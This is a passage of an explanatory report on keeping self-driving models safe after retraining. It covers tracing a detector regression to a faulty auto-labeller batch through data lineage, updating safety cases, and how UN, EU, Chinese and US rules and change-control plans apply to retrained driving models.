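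2. Engineers replay the recording through the stored models. Release 42's detector first finds the worker at 8 metres, and release 41's at 31 metres, so the new detector has a regression.
3. The training records show the same code and settings for both detectors. The new one also learned from three more label batches, numbered 310, 311 and 312.
4. People search the raw recordings of each batch for crouching workers. In batches 310 and 312, about 3% of these workers have no box. In batch 311, 65% have none.
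5. The batch records show that version 9.2 of the auto-labeller produced batch 311, and version 9.1 the other two. An engineer had raised the confidence threshold in 9.2, which removed the boxes of many people in unusual positions. The batch still passed its audit of 3,000 pedestrians, because only four of them were crouching.

This is still only a strong suspicion. To test it, engineers train the detector ten times with different random seeds, five times on the original labels and five times on labels that people have corrected. All five detectors trained on the original labels find the worker too late, and the other five find him in time. If the labels made no difference, this exact split would occur by chance only once in 252 times.

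The next job is to find out what else is affected. Batch 311 is the wrong place to start, because version 9.2 may have produced other batches too. Engineers start from the auto-labeller and follow every link forwards:

| What the search finds | Link to the fault | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Detector in release 42, on 900 cars | Trained on batch 311 | Returns the cars to release 41 |
| Detector for release 43, still in testing | Trained on batch 311 | Stops the tests and retrains it |
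| Label batches 315 and 318 | Version 9.2 produced them | Relabels them |
| Prediction model for a delivery van | Trained on batch 315 | Retests it near roadworks |
| Auto-labeller version 9.3 | Learned partly from batch 318 | Withdraws it and checks its labels |
| A test set of roadworks scenes | Version 9.2 labelled it | Has people relabel it and repeats the tests |

The near miss revealed only the first item. The test set may be the most serious finding, because it could have hidden the same fault in every model the company tested on it. Without lineage, the engineers would have had to re-audit every batch and guess which models had used the bad ones.

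### Keeping the safety case up to date

A corrected detector also needs an up-to-date safety case. Engineers use change-impact analysis to find which parts of the safety argument a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.

In the example, a claim about braking distance stays valid because the brakes haven't changed. The claim that the detector misses few pedestrians becomes invalid because its evidence comes from testing the old detector. The new detector may well be better, but nobody has shown that yet. A claim about prediction near roadworks becomes uncertain because the unchanged prediction model will receive different inputs. For each invalid or uncertain claim, the engineers estimate the cost of new evidence and decide whether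 to get it by proof, simulation or manual review.

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research that found this upkeep to be mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and impact analyses to be too pessimistic in general. Some pessimism is reasonable for neural networks, because retraining can cause regressions unrelated to the new data. If one network does all the driving, each retraining puts almost every earlier driving test result in doubt. A data centre can repeat the simulations overnight, but vehicle tests and expert reviews take much longer. The company needs a written rule for how large a change must be before the vehicle tests and reviews are repeated too.

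Developers should also draft the safety argument before they collect most of the evidence. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many carmakers still put the argument together at the end of development. Citing earlier work, they warn that engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. An automated pipeline makes this more tempting because it produces thousands of test results every night. The team recommends starting with an early version of the argument, developing it along with the vehicle, and maintaining it for as long as the vehicle is on the road.

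After release, safety performance indicators show whether the safety case still holds. Each is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim. For example, a safety case may assume that remote staff give a wrong answer at most once in 500 queries. If they give three wrong answers in the first 400, the assumption is in doubt, because an error rate of one in 500 would produce three or more only about 5% of the time. Someone then has to reopen every claim that relies on the assumption, even if no car has crashed. A business measure such as average waiting time isn't tied to a claim, so a bad result doesn't identify which part of the safety case to re-examine.

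### Assurance 2.0 and Wayve

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, is the most relevant recent attempt to organise all this. It applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's AV2.0 system, which uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. Assurance 2.0 adds "defeaters" to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, for example that the auto-labeller and the detector may miss the same people. Engineers have to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

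To avoid leaving gaps, Chen and colleagues divide a vehicle's life into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars in service. At each stage they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials (including datasets) and organisation involved, and how the company checks each one. That makes ten smaller arguments per stage, or at least 150 in total, not counting defeaters.

They published three worked examples. The first covers requirements and data, the second covers the people who run the tests, and the third covers methods for looking after cars on the road. The third includes steps for handling a change: assessing its impact, repeating the tests, updating the requirements and the safety case, and informing everyone affected.

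The examples show how to organise a safety case, but they are weak evidence that Wayve's cars are safe. The company supports its claim that a test manager is competent with a CV and a report that checks it against set criteria, and its claim that monitoring is adequate with a description of the method and an audit report. An audit can confirm that a monitoring procedure exists without showing how many faults it catches. The published tables for these examples also contain no defeaters, which are a main attraction of the method.

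Most of the automation is still planned. Chen and colleagues record the arguments in spreadsheets, and they leave software for turning them into diagrams and a way to quantify confidence in the evidence to future work. They say the structure makes updates more efficient, but they don't report how long an update took with or without it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have automated more, but for a much simpler machine. Their software rebuilds part of the safety argument whenever a requirement or result changes in one of their two verification tools. Engineers must still link results from the other tool by hand, and the stages for monitoring and later updates have been designed but not built. They demonstrated the software on a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store. The robot's mathematical model is small enough for software to check every possible sequence of events, which is not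 feasible for a car in city traffic.

Software that updates a safety case can replace an old test result with a new one, but it may not detect that the result no longer supports the claim. For example, if a company stops human label review, the updated safety case may show a lower miss rate only because the labels have got worse. A person, or a check written for this purpose, still has to detect this.

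### What a retrained model needs before release

Most vehicle laws don't mention retraining, so how they apply to a retrained model depends on whether the update changes something that an authority has approved. Countries differ in how much they approve in advance. In Europe, an authority examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

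| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What a retrained driving model needs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | In force since 2021 | Prior approval if it affects what an existing approval covers. Otherwise neither approval nor notice, but the manufacturer has to record why |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Not yet in force | Likely to depend on whether the change affects the approved system |
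| EU type approval | In force | Notice if it changes the approval documents. The authority decides whether it also needs a new or extended approval |
| EU AI Act | Doesn't apply its high-risk duties directly to type-approved vehicles | Neither |
| Chinese rules on over-the-air updates | In force | Notice before any update, and prior approval for automated driving at Level 3 or above |
| US federal law | In force | Neither, but the company has to report a safety defect once it identifies one |

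### UN rules on updates and automated driving

In countries that have adopted it, including those of the EU, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, installing and recording updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses each update itself. If an update affects something covered by a type approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before installing it.

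The regulation also introduced a software identifier, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the identifier through a connector in the car. For each identifier, the manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions before and after an update, with data such as hashes to confirm that the files are unchanged. The manufacturer must also record which vehicles an update is for and whether the update suits them.

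A manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different models, if the manufacturer judged that retraining didn't affect the approval. To identify which model a car was running, an investigator needs the register or, better still, the model's own hash.

The UN has also drafted the first global rules for automated driving systems as a whole. Countries voted on June 24, 2026 to put the same requirements into two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part, and all of them voted in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks.

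This vote didn't bring Draft Regulation 185 into force. In its official notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The draft will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object.

The second agreement, from 1998, includes the United States, China and Canada. Its version of the rules is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Countries don't have to accept each other's approvals, and each has to put the rules into its own law before they bind anyone there.

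According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The drafts rely more on these than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a UN session record published by GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

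This approach suits software that changes often, because a company can learn to pass a fixed test without making its vehicles drive more safely. But an authority then has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. No authority has yet approved a vehicle under Regulation 185, so there is no precedent for how much retraining a manufacturer may do before it has to return to the authority.

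### The European Union

The European Union already has a regulation for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, and to run a safety management system.

Under the EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer must tell the authority without delay about any change to the details in its approval documents. The authority then decides whether to revise the documents, extend the approval or require a new approval. A manufacturer that lists an exact model version in those documents will have to report every retraining, while one that describes only the function and its limits may have to report less often. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the description general, but an authority that wants to follow each model has a reason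 to ask for more detail.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because the Act groups them with products that already have their own safety laws. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight may therefore apply to cars later, through type approval.

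### China

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology divides over-the-air updates into three groups. A carmaker has to file a notice before any update. If the update affects safety or certain other technical properties, the carmaker also has to submit evidence that the car still meets the rules. A change to the approved technical parameters requires an amendment to the product's approval. An update to automated driving at Level 3 or above needs the ministry's approval. At Level 3 the car drives itself but a person has to take over on request, and at Level 4 no one has to take over while the car is within its operating conditions.

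A retrained model for a driver-assistance system therefore needs at least a notice, and one for a robotaxi needs approval. As written, these rules treat retraining more strictly than the others compared here. Slow approval could delay a repair, so a company needs a way to restrict or stop its cars while it waits.

China also published its own standard for these systems, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) had reported in June that mandatory national standards would build on the global regulation and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4.

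### The United States

No federal agency approves a self-driving car's software before release. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The manufacturer can also install a retrained model without telling NHTSA.

A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA within five working days, even if a software update has already fixed it. Waymo therefore filed its school-bus recall after the hotfix had reached every affected car. A standing NHTSA order also requires companies to report certain crashes, and the report form has a field for the software version.

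States can add requirements. In California, a company with a driverless permit has to ask the DMV before it makes a material change, such as driving in a new area. Retraining a model for the existing area doesn't obviously count as a material change. The DMV can also suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's in November.

The global regulation doesn't change this yet. NHTSA asked for views on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* to help decide the American position, including how the draft might relate to future domestic action.

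American companies can therefore fix faults quickly, without waiting for an official review. But nobody outside the company has to examine a retrained model until it has caused a problem. Complete lineage matters most under such a system because regulators can only reconstruct the decision afterwards.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then release any update that stays within the plan without a new application, though other changes may need one.

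The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, which also doesn't apply directly to cars. If a company describes future changes to a high-risk system in its first assessment, it doesn't need another assessment when it makes them.

A plan for a pedestrian detector might allow retraining on new logs from cities where the fleet already drives, with the same network structure and an approved version of the auto-labeller. It could require a miss rate below a set limit for each important group, no new dangerous failures in the scenario library, and a staged rollout. It would not cover a new type of sensor or a first freeway service.

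Such bounds are harder to set for driving than for most medical software. A program that looks for tumours in a scan gives its result to a doctor to consider, whereas a car acts on its detector's output at once, and other parts of the software respond to that output. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in prediction that affected a feature nobody had altered. A plan that limits only the data and the network structure could let through a similar fault. The approved tests therefore have to cover the complete driving system, and the regulator needs the right to inspect the lineage of any update the company releases under the plan.
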